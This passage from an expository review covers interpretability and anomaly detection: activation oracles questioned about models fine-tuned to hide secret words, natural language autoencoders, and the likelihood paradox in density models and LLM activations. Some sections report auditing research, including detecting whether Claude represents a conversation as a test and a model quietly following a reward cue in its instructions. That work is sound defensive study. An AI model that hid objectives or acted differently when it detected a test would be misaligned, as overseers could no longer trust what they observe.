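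The oracle and the target are copies of the same chat model, each with its own adapter, a small set of added weights. The oracle's adapter is trained on about a million examples that pair saved activations with desired answers.

An oracle can also guess from the question alone, so its accuracy needs a baseline. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) built an oracle for an image generator and asked it 6,000 questions about the finished image. They repeated the test without activations and with activations shuffled between questions. Accuracy was low in both cases, so the oracle's correct answers depended on the particular activation.

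### Twenty secret words

Torrielli and colleagues wanted to know when to trust an oracle's answer. They used 20 target models, each fine-tuned to give hints about a different secret word, such as "moon", "blue" or "song", without ever writing it. With 100 prompts for each target and three questions for the oracle, they had 6,000 samples per method and oracle. Without activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, so no method could be right more than 5% of the time.

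The four oracles had 8 to 27 billion parameters and came from two model families, Qwen and Gemma. For three of them, the researchers chose the layer with the highest accuracy on this task, which an auditor who knows none of the secrets couldn't do. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41% at three quarters of the model's depth but only 6% at half.

They compared five ways to get a confidence:

- Answer probability: the oracle writes its most likely answer, and the confidence is the probability of the tokens that spell the answer word.
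- Agreement: the oracle answers 20 times at a fixed sampling temperature. The most frequent word is the answer, and its share is the confidence.
- Written number: the oracle is asked how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100.
- Label scoring: the oracle must choose between "very low", "low", "medium", "high" and "very high". The confidence is the probability it gives to "very high", whichever label it would choose.
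- Forced choice: the researchers compute the probability of each of the 20 words as the answer and rescale these to add up to 1.

The table gives the ECE for each oracle and the range of accuracy and AUROC across the four.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.131 | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |
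| Agreement, temperature 1 | 0.057 | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.134 | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Agreement, best temperature for each oracle | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 17–42% | 0.74–0.88 |
| Answer probability | 0.255 | 0.131 | 0.037 | 0.151 | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 |
| Label scoring | 0.425 | 0.069 | 0.181 | 0.088 | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 |
| Written number | 0.582 | 0.753 | 0.783 | 0.562 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |

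### Why the methods differ

Forced choice did best because the oracles often had information that their free-text answers left out. At least 98% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words and were instead "secret", "password", "yes" or blank. On those same samples, forced choice found the right word 32% to 48% of the time.

Suppose an oracle assigns 60% probability to "secret", 25% to "password", 6% to "blue", 4% to the other 19 candidates together and 5% to everything else. Its free-text answer is "secret". Forced choice uses only the 10% assigned to the 20 candidates, so it returns "blue" with 60% confidence. With forced choice, at least 90% of the more confident half of the answers were correct for every oracle.

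The 60% applies only when the true word is on the list of 20. If it isn't, forced choice still returns one of those words, possibly with high confidence. An auditor looking for an unknown objective doesn't have a complete list.

For free text, agreement over 20 samples was the most reliable measure of confidence. The probability of a single string was too low on the Qwen oracles because the same answer can be written in many ways. Counting answer words across the samples combines these forms. But agreement measures how consistently the oracle answers, which can differ from how often it is right. On Gemma-2-9B at a temperature of 0.3, nearly all the samples agreed, but only 22% of the answers were correct, and the ECE was 0.613. Raising the temperature to 1.75 made the samples more varied and lowered the ECE to 0.040.

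Torrielli and colleagues use a few secrets that the auditor knows to choose the temperature at which average agreement equals accuracy. They find that five secrets are enough to get close to the best result. When no labels are available, they recommend a temperature of 1 because its worst ECE, 0.177, is lower than that of the other free-text methods. A temperature of 1.5 has a lower worst ECE, 0.131, and slightly lower accuracy, but we know this only from testing these four oracles.

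The written number carried no useful information. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" on nearly every sample but was right 21.7% of the time, which accounts for its ECE of 0.783. On Qwen3.6-27B, the numbers were higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of chat models to state high confidence whether or not they are right.

Label scoring uses nearly the same question and recovers some of the information. "Very high" was the most likely label on almost every sample, so an oracle that wrote only its top label would be as uninformative as before. But the probability of that label varied and tended to be higher for correct answers.

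### What a low calibration error leaves out

With enough labels, standard corrections can give even the written number an excellent ECE. Torrielli and colleagues fitted such corrections on a random half of the samples and tested them on the rest. Platt scaling brought the ECE to between 0.009 and 0.017. The corrected confidence for every answer is close to the oracle's overall accuracy, so it is calibrated but can't be used to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

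The corrections worked less well on new secret words. When the researchers fitted them on 10 of the words and tested them on the other 10, the ECE of the answer probability on Qwen3-8B was 0.128, compared with 0.018 for the random split. The words differ greatly in difficulty. On the Qwen3-8B oracle, agreement at temperature 1 found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12%, and on Gemma-2-9B it never found "song" or "wave". The 6,000 samples therefore contain only 20 independent secret words. The main methods ranked the same when the researchers resampled the words, but the confidence for a new word could be far off.

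The task is also unusually easy to grade. Torrielli and colleagues cite an earlier test of activation oracles on safety questions, in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Agreement among 20 generic answers would be weak evidence about the target model.

### Natural language autoencoders

The question put to an oracle can suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents a method that needs no question. It trains two language models together. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation. The training loss is the squared distance between h and its reconstruction.

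Both models start from Claude's summaries of the texts that produced the activations. At that point, the reconstruction usually explains 30% to 40% of the activations' variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to better reconstructions, and the figure rises to between 60% and 80%.

The explanations contain false statements at what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call a substantial rate, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean historical records, an explanation claimed that the text mentioned a particular chronicle that it did not mention. They found three patterns:

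- Claims about the theme of a text were more often true than claims about names or quotations.
- Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more often true.
- Deleting a true claim from an explanation worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this was too noisy to check individual claims.

A model checked the claims against the text, so the patterns hold for statements about the input. Nobody can check statements about the target model's internal reasoning this way.

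The training loss can be low even if the explanations are false. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "rabbit" whenever the activation encoded a carrot, and "carrot" whenever it encoded a rabbit. The reconstructor could learn the swap, and the loss would be as low as before. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction. This is evidence against a hidden code in the wording, but it doesn't rule out a consistent swap, which translation would preserve. The evidence against such swaps is that the explanations got better during training at predicting facts the researchers already knew, such as a user's occupation.

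A decoder's explanations can identify activations reliably without describing them equally well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations from a related decoder picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better.

How often a claim appears across many sampled explanations depends on a training setting, so it can't be read as the probability that the claim is true. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer to earn reward, not to match frequencies, and penalizes it for departing from the starting model. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal verbalizer multiplies the starting probability of each text by exp(reward/β). If two texts start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward, the odds in its favour are 2.7 to 1 for β = 0.1 and 22,000 to 1 for β = 0.01.

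Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that their measure is calibrated either. They used explanations to detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 represented a conversation as a test, and flagged the conversation if the explanation for any of 50 sampled tokens mentioned this. If each explanation independently had a 1% chance of mentioning a test falsely, they would flag about 40% of ordinary conversations. They actually flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. Flags became more or less frequent, as expected, when the researchers made the tests more realistic or steered the model. They conclude that the measure can compare conditions but doesn't show how strongly the model believes a conversation is a test.

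Later work by Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tries to reduce the false claims. They point out that squared error rewards only a good single guess. Suppose one explanation fits activations of −1 and +1 equally often, and another fits a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1 in both cases, so squared error cannot distinguish the two explanations. Their Flow-NLA replaces the reconstructor with a model of the whole distribution of activations that fit a text. On three model families, it kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth of false claims.

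*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also reports fewer false claims, in a version that reads several layers and positions. Long training can hurt performance on some auditing tasks, although every measure improved early on.

### Decodable and used

Even if a perfectly calibrated probe gives a 99% probability that an activation encodes a concept, the network may not use that encoding. Suppose the concept sets two numbers in the activation, h1 and h2, to +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent, and later layers use only h1. A probe on h2 would always be right, but setting h2 to zero would not change any output. Huang and colleagues found a real example in their addition network, where the activations at the plus sign contained digits that later layers hardly used.

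The probe's labels record whether the concept applies to the input. They contain no information about what later layers do, so more of these labels can't show whether the network uses the concept. A correlation between the probe and the network's output can't show this either, because in the example h2 predicts every output that depends on h1.

To test whether the network uses a concept, we have to change the part of the activation that carries it, leave the rest alone, and see whether the output changes as predicted. If the output doesn't change, the network may still use the concept elsewhere. In this example, changing h2 has no effect, but the network uses the concept through h1. A change in the output can also mislead, because a large enough push in almost any direction disturbs the output. Convincing evidence therefore includes a random change of the same size for comparison, a prediction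 of the specific effect, and a check that unrelated behaviour stays the same.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran two such tests by editing explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", and the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", along with related words, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house", but they count only about half of the attempts as successful. Replacing the activation outright had no effect on this model, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

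The added vector came from a text full of the word "mouse", so it might just have made that word more likely. The other test, which avoids this problem, asked the model for an odd number while its instructions said that even numbers earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalized. After this, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and it always answered with a number. The edit didn't name any odd number, so this is better evidence that the model was using what the explanation described. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't appear in the public version of the model.

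Yamamoto and colleagues used their oracle to find components of the image generator that contribute to an attribute, such as a colour. They used gradients to estimate how much each component affects the oracle's answer. When they changed the highest-ranked components, the attribute changed in the finished images. This is evidence that the generator uses those components to produce the attribute, whereas a change in the oracle's answer alone would only show what that answer depends on.

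One could also calibrate the probability that the network uses the concept on a given input. For each of several thousand inputs, one would change the concept's part of the activation, run the rest of the network, and label the input by whether the output changed as predicted. A second probe trained on these labels would estimate the probability for new inputs, and held-out interventions would test its calibration. The probability would hold only for that kind of intervention at that strength, since a change twice as large could affect more outputs.

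## Why density estimates fail in high dimensions

A probe returns a probability for every activation, even one unlike anything in its training data. To catch such cases, one could fit a density model to ordinary data and distrust any new point with a low density. This idea is much older than the study of activations, and it rests on a short argument:

1. Unusual points have low density.
2. A well-trained model estimates density accurately.
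3. So flagging the points with a low estimated density will find the unusual ones.

Experiments on images showed in 2018 that the conclusion can be badly wrong, and later work found problems with both premises.

### House numbers that outscored photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a coupling flow for images, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then used it to compute the densities of images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. SVHN is out-of-distribution (OOD) for this model, meaning it comes from a different distribution than the training data.

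Each image has 3,072 numbers. The scores below are the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by 3,072, so a lower score means a higher density.

| Images scored by the CIFAR-10 flow | Bits per number |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, used in training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, new | 3.464 |
| SVHN | 2.389 |
| Constant images | 0.589 |

Images of house numbers had log-densities about 3,300 bits higher on average than new CIFAR-10 images, a factor of roughly 10^994 in density. A density threshold would have accepted the house numbers and rejected the CIFAR-10 images.

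Researchers now call this the likelihood paradox. Nalisnick and colleagues also found it in a variational autoencoder and in PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows didn't remove the paradox. A flow trained on SVHN correctly gives house numbers the higher density, so the effect is not symmetric. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same paradox in continuous flows for speech synthesis.

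### Samples avoid the densest point

A standard normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions is densest at zero, but its samples almost never come near zero. The squared length of a sample is a sum of 4,096 independent squares that each average 1, so it is close to 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. The length is therefore about 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Since the density is proportional to exp(−|x|²/2), the centre is about e^2048 times as dense as a typical sample.

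Almost no samples fall near the centre because that region has so little volume. The volume of a thin shell of radius r is proportional to r^4095. Moving from radius 64 to radius 32 multiplies the density by 10^667 but divides the volume of the shell by 10^1233, so the shell at 32 holds almost no probability.

The typical set of a distribution contains the points whose negative log-density is close to the entropy, which is the average negative log-density. For this normal distribution, the typical set is a thin shell at radius 64. The centre is the densest point but is also extremely unusual, so Premise 1 fails there.

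Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected that the house numbers are like the centre of the normal distribution. The CIFAR-10 flow gives them a high density, but none of its samples look like house numbers. They proposed a test that flags densities that are too high as well as those that are too low:

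1. Average the negative log-density over the training data to estimate the entropy.
2. Draw many batches of M examples from held-out data and record how far each batch's average lies from this estimate.
3. Set the threshold so that 99% of these batches fall within it.
4. Flag a new batch if its average lies further away, in either direction.

With the CIFAR-10 flow, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image SVHN batches, while flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with more categories, even with 150 images per batch. With a flow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the log-densities of CIFAR images had nearly the same distribution as those of the faces, so no threshold could separate the two.

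Density is a single number, so very different points in a space with thousands of dimensions can have the same density. The vector (64, 0, 0, …, 0) has the same density as a typical sample from the normal distribution above, so it passes the typicality test, even though its first coordinate is 64 standard deviations from the mean. The test misses many outliers because it can only find those with an unusual density.

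### Density depends on the coordinates

Let x be a standard normal variable. Its density is 0.40 at 0 and 0.0044 at 3, so 3 seems more unusual. We can also describe each x by u = Φ(x), the probability of a value below x. The slope of Φ at x equals the density of x, so the change-of-variables formula divides the density by itself, and u has density 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. The two points become 0.5 and 0.9987, which have the same density.

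Another map can reverse the ranking. If its slope at x is the square of the density there, the new density is 1 divided by the old one, or 2.5 at the first point and 226 at the second. Both maps are invertible, so they lose no information about x. In many dimensions, a map built one coordinate at a time can make almost any smooth distribution uniform. The same construction is used to prove that flows can represent almost any smooth distribution.

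Changing units or rotating the space multiplies every density by the same constant, so the ranking of points by density stays the same. Nonlinear changes of coordinates, such as taking logarithms, can alter it. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) use such changes to argue that detecting anomalies by density relies on strong assumptions that usually go unstated. Their argument applies even to a perfect model, so better training can't solve the problem.

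One might reply that some coordinates, such as the pixel values of an image, are more natural than others. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) makes this reply precise, starting from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) also present in *Machine Learning*, their review for physicists. If ordinary points have density P(x) and outliers have density Q(x), the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) catches at least as many outliers as any other score at any given rate of false alarms.

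If the outliers are uniform, Q(x) is constant and the ratio depends only on P(x). Järve and colleagues show that a density threshold is then optimal. Choosing coordinates therefore amounts to making an assumption about the outliers. Images with uniformly distributed pixel values look like television static, not like images of house numbers.

### What training leaves undetermined

The amount of data Premise 2 requires grows very quickly with dimension. Cutting each axis of a 2,048-dimensional space in half produces more than 10^616 cells, so a billion activations leave almost all of them empty. A kernel density estimate places a small bump at every sample and averages the bumps. For a smooth density in d dimensions, its squared error with n samples typically shrinks no faster than n^(−4/(d+4)). At that rate, reducing the error to a tenth takes about 18 times as much data in one dimension,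 3,200 times as much in ten dimensions, and 10^513 times as much in 2,048.

Neural density models can do far better than this because they make stronger assumptions about the shape of the density. Those assumptions also determine the density where there are no data, and the training loss hardly constrains them there. Suppose a model is a mixture of 99.9% the true distribution P and 0.1% some unrelated distribution Q. Its average loss on data from P is at most 0.001 nats above the minimum, a difference few experiments could detect. But at any point, its log-density is at most 6.9 nats below that of a perfect model of Q. If Q is much more concentrated than P, points from Q can have log-densities thousands of nats higher than points from P.

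Accuracy on the training data isn't guaranteed either. Data often vary in far fewer directions than the number of values in each data point. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites estimates of 11 and 26 for CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary locally, compared with 3,072 values per image. A flow trained on such data can raise its likelihood without limit, as in the earlier example of the toy unit's lump at zero, and still get the distribution wrong along the surface on which the data lie.

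For example, let x be standard normal and let y always be exactly 0. A model with independent normal distributions of standard deviations a for x and s for y has an average log-density of

−ln a − 1/(2a²) − ln s − 1.84.

With the correct a = 1 and s = 0.01, the average log-likelihood is 2.27. With the wrong a = 10 and s = 0.0001, it rises to 5.06, and shrinking s further raises it without limit. A high likelihood is therefore no evidence that the model has learned how x is distributed. This failure is called manifold overfitting, where a manifold is a smooth surface of any dimension.

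Adding noise to the data gives training a best solution, but the amount of noise affects which points look unusual. If y has noise with standard deviation 0.01, the log density at a point 0.05 off the line is 12.5 nats lower than at the centre, the same as for a point on the line at x = 5. If the standard deviation is 0.001, the log density is 1,250 nats lower at the point off the line but still only 12.5 nats lower at x = 5.

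### Texture counts for more than objects

Image flows also show how a model's design affects its densities. Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, argue that small-scale features, which all natural images share, dominate the likelihood. To score an image, they took the difference between each pixel and the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, used a histogram to estimate the probability of each difference, and added up the log-probabilities. This crude score contains almost no information about objects, but its rank correlation with Glow's log-density was above 0.83.

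Flows trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (which contains only house numbers) and a broad collection of web images also ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96. Kim and colleagues report that Kirichenko and colleagues had already traced the paradox to strong correlations between neighbouring pixels.

Schirrmeister and colleagues then replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of the image, with fully connected ones. They trained both versions on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and used handwritten digits as outliers. The fully connected flow was a worse density model, at 4.8 bits per dimension compared with 2.9, but it was much better at detecting the digits. Its AUROC, here the chance that a random clothing image has a higher density than a random digit, was 0.81, compared with 0.15 for the convolutional flow.

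### The entropy decomposition

A short derivation shows when outliers score higher on average. Let P be the distribution of the training data, Q that of the outliers, and p the model's density. As with the loss of a conditional flow, the average of −log p over data from P is the entropy H(P) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖p). Hence

E_P[log p] = −H(P) − KL(P‖p),

and similarly for Q. Subtracting the two equations gives

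E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = H(Q) − H(P) + KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p).

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) credits this decomposition to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. For a perfect model, p equals P and KL(P‖p) is zero, so outliers score higher on average exactly when their entropy H(Q) is lower than H(P) by more than KL(Q‖P), the penalty for not fitting the model.

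The published scores give a rough lower bound on KL(Q‖p) for the house numbers in SVHN. A flow trained on SVHN scored 2.057 bits per dimension on new SVHN images, and an average score can't be lower than the entropy, so H(Q) is at most 2.057. The CIFAR-10 flow scored 2.389 on the same images, so KL(Q‖p) is at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 flow therefore fits the house numbers badly. The paradox arises because the house numbers are so much simpler than the photographs that the difference in entropy outweighs the poor fit.

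The same thing happens with normal distributions and a perfect model. Suppose ordinary points are standard normal in every coordinate, and outliers have the same mean but half the standard deviation. In each dimension, the outliers' entropy is lower by 0.69 and their KL divergence from the ordinary distribution is only 0.32, so their average log-density is higher by 0.37, and this difference adds up across dimensions. The table gives the AUROC of the true density for these outliers and for outliers with twice the standard deviation.

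| Dimensions | Outliers half as spread out | Outliers twice as spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 1 |

In 100 dimensions, the density separates the two groups almost perfectly in both cases, but in the first case it ranks them in the wrong order.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the house numbers in much the same way. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but the variance of SVHN is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. Using a second-order approximation, they showed that this lower variance should give house numbers a higher density under any simplified flow that changes volume by the same factor everywhere. They call the approximation crude, but they confirmed its prediction that reducing an image's contrast raises its density.

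### Comparing with a background model

A likelihood ratio avoids several of these problems. We train a second model g on a broad background distribution and score each point by log p(x) − log g(x). A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the score stays the same. The entropies also cancel, and the average advantage of ordinary data over outliers becomes

KL(P‖g) − KL(P‖p) + KL(Q‖p) − KL(Q‖g).

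This is positive if p fits the ordinary data better than g does and g fits the outliers better than p does. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ratio is also the optimal score if g is exactly the distribution of the outliers, but in practice g is a guess at that distribution.

Schirrmeister and colleagues trained the background model on 80 Million Tiny Images, the broad collection of web images mentioned above. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.088 to 0.939 for SVHN, but only from 0.517 to 0.668 for CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ in which objects they show, so a model of one probably fits the other almost as well as the background model does.

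The two models also need similar designs. When the background model was a version of PixelCNN instead of Glow, the AUROC for SVHN was only 0.166. PixelCNN is a better density model than Glow, and the improvement is larger on CIFAR images than on SVHN images. Using PixelCNN therefore lowers KL(P‖g) more than KL(Q‖g), which reduces the scores of CIFAR images more than those of SVHN images.

Without suitable background data, one can use just part of the flow. Glow processes an image at three scales, and the last one mostly describes the image's overall layout. The log-density from this scale alone had an AUROC of 0.929 for SVHN and 0.600 for CIFAR-100. This method depends on the structure of images, and it isn't clear what part of an activation would correspond to the last scale.

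### Correcting for entropy and dimension

The decomposition suggests another repair, which is to raise the outliers' entropy. Kim and Yoon first did this by adding noise only to the house numbers. The AUROC rose to nearly 1 once the noise reached about 1% of the pixel range. A real detector can't do this because it doesn't know which images are outliers, so their method, SPEM, adjusts the noise to each image:

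1. An image classifier trained on other data converts the new image into a feature vector.
2. The highest cosine similarity between this vector and that of any training image is λ.
3. Every pixel receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ).
4. The flow computes the density of the noisy image, and a low density marks an outlier.

The comparison of SPEM with earlier repairs used a residual flow and ten pairs of image collections. Four of the pairs appear below, with the training data named first. The compression score corrects the density for how much a standard image compressor shrinks the image.

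| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | CelebA, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.582 | 0.979 |
| Compression score | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.574 | 0.341 |
| Typicality | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.608 | 0.969 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.183 | 0.087 |
| SPEM | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similarity λ alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

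Each earlier fix helps with house numbers but does worse than guessing on at least one other pair. SPEM does well on every pair, but so does λ without any density model. When Kim and Yoon replaced the noisy image with pure noise whose standard deviation was proportional to 1 − λ, the flow did about as well. They present SPEM as evidence that entropy drives the ranking and don't claim that it beats similarity. The results support this interpretation but give little reason to use the density in practice when good features are available.

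Another test used much less informative artificial similarities, with an AUROC of about 0.76. SPEM reached 0.78 to 0.82, so the flow added some information to λ. However, the training data in this test were always house numbers, and the plain density had an AUROC of at least 0.995 on the same pairs, so the added noise hurt far more than it helped.

Local intrinsic dimension offers another way to recognize points that are dense but improbable. For example, a model of 100 numbers might put 99.9% of its probability in a standard normal and the remaining 0.1% in a narrow part with the same centre. The narrow part has the same spread as the broad one in 10 directions, but a standard deviation of only 0.01 in the other 90. Because it is so thin, it is 0.001 × 100^90 = 10^177 times as dense as the broad part at the centre, yet only one sample in a thousand comes from it. At scales above 0.01, the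 narrow part has an intrinsic dimension of about 10, so measuring the dimension around each point can reveal it.

According to Kim and colleagues, a 2024 method by Kamkari and colleagues sets thresholds on both the likelihood and the local intrinsic dimension, so a point would count as ordinary only if both are high enough. Such a method may reject simple ordinary points, and it can't recognize outliers that are as complex as the training data. Intrinsic dimension is also hard to measure when it is large. Kim and colleagues found that two standard estimators underestimated it even for 50 independent normal variables.

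### Why the paradox is rare in tables

Kim and colleagues tested whether the paradox also affects tabular data, where each example is a row of measurements or categories. They trained a simple coupling flow on the normal examples of 47 datasets and scored new examples by density alone. The flow's average AUROC was 0.858, higher than that of any of 13 other detectors. They tuned every method for its average result on these same datasets, so all the averages are somewhat optimistic.

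The AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, of yeast proteins, where it was 0.465. Eight of the other detectors also scored below 0.5 on this dataset, so the data are hard to separate by any of these methods, and the result does not indicate a problem specific to densities.

They give two reasons for the difference from images. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, and the columns are less strongly correlated than pixels. As a rough measure of correlation, they divide the estimated intrinsic dimension by the number of columns. This ratio is at most 2% for four standard image collections, but 39% to 81% for their example tables.

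To test the effect of dimension, they reduced images to fewer, approximately independent components and trained a new flow on these. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and SVHN as the outliers, the AUROC rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. With the datasets swapped, it fell from 0.99 to 0.86. Both results moved toward 0.5, as the values in the table for normal distributions do when the number of dimensions falls.

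Low dimension can therefore explain why any paradox in tables would be mild, but not why the ranking was correct on 46 of the 47 datasets. By the decomposition, the ranking is correct only if the outliers have enough entropy or fit the model badly enough. Anomalies in tables are often scattered measurements, such as faults or unusual patients, which would meet this condition. A table whose anomalies were as uniform and simple as house numbers could show the paradox even with few columns.

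## Density models of activations as anomaly detectors

Image flows fail as anomaly detectors largely because textures dominate the density of pixels. The last layers of an image classifier discard much of the texture and keep the information that distinguishes objects, so a density model of their activations might give unfamiliar objects a low density. These activations can also have far fewer dimensions than the images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 512.

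In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained one diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels and another on the ResNet-18 activations of the same images. The pixel model again assigned higher densities to house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs. Density worked better as a detector with the activation model.

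Outperforming detectors that use pixels is a weak test, though. Much simpler detectors can also use a trained network's activations, and a flow or diffusion model is worth training only if it beats them.

### A single Gaussian as the baseline

The simplest density model of activations is one multivariate normal distribution, or Gaussian, with the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of a sample of ordinary activations. Its anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

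d²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

The Gaussian's log-density is −d²/2 plus a constant, so density falls as the Mahalanobis distance d grows. Suppose two coordinates have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because these coordinates rarely deviate from their means in opposite directions.

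An invertible linear map, such as a rotation or a change of units, leaves every Mahalanobis distance unchanged if we recompute the mean and covariance afterwards. The usual Mahalanobis detector for classifiers, from Lee and colleagues (2018), uses a separate mean for each class and one shared covariance matrix, and scores an activation by its distance from the nearest class mean.

Even this model needs a lot of data. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the covariance matrix has 8.4 million distinct entries. If the data are normally distributed and we estimate the matrix from 10,000 activations, d² averages 4,096 on those activations but about 6,900 on new ones from the same distribution. A threshold based on the fitting data would flag practically every new activation, so the threshold has to be set on held-out data. With fewer samples than dimensions, the estimated Σ has no inverse. Lee and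 colleagues then use a pseudo-inverse, which ignores every direction in which the sample doesn't vary, so an anomaly that appears only in those directions doesn't change the score.

The distance also adds up deviations in all directions, so variation in the others can hide a large deviation in one. Suppose ordinary activations are standard normal in 4,096 dimensions, and anomalies differ only by a shift of 5 standard deviations in one direction. A probe that knows the direction separates the two groups almost perfectly. But the shift adds only 25 on average to d², which has a standard deviation of about 91 among ordinary activations, so the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance is 0.58. In 10 dimensions, the same shift gives an AUROC of about 0.99. Even an AUROC of 0.9 in 4,096 dimensions would require a shift of about 13 standard deviations. The true density has the same weakness here, because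 it ranks these points in the same order.

### What language-model activations look like

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few entries of the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. The table gives magnitudes at one layer of three language models.

| Magnitude of an entry | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
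| Largest | 2,622 | 1,264 | 7,100 |
| Tenth largest | 45.7 | 43.5 | 182.8 |
| Top 1% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Top 10% | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

These tails are much heavier than a normal distribution's. In a normal distribution with a median magnitude of 0.2, the top 1% would start at about 0.8, and the largest of ten million entries would be only about 1.6. But the table pools all coordinates, so part of the tail could come from some coordinates having a larger scale than others. Sun and colleagues also counted coordinates that often exceed 6 in magnitude, and found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which hold the massive values.

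The massive values appear in very few fixed coordinates and only at certain tokens. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur in coordinates 2100 and 4743 of the first token, whatever that token is. In LLaMA2-7B, they also appear at the first full stop or line break, and in Mixtral at words such as "and" and "of". The values barely depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the value largest in magnitude in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5, with a standard deviation of 14.6.

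When Sun and colleagues set four of these massive activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B, the model's average accuracy on five question sets fell from 69% to 37%, but replacing them with their averages had almost no effect. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that attention in later layers concentrates on the tokens where they occur.

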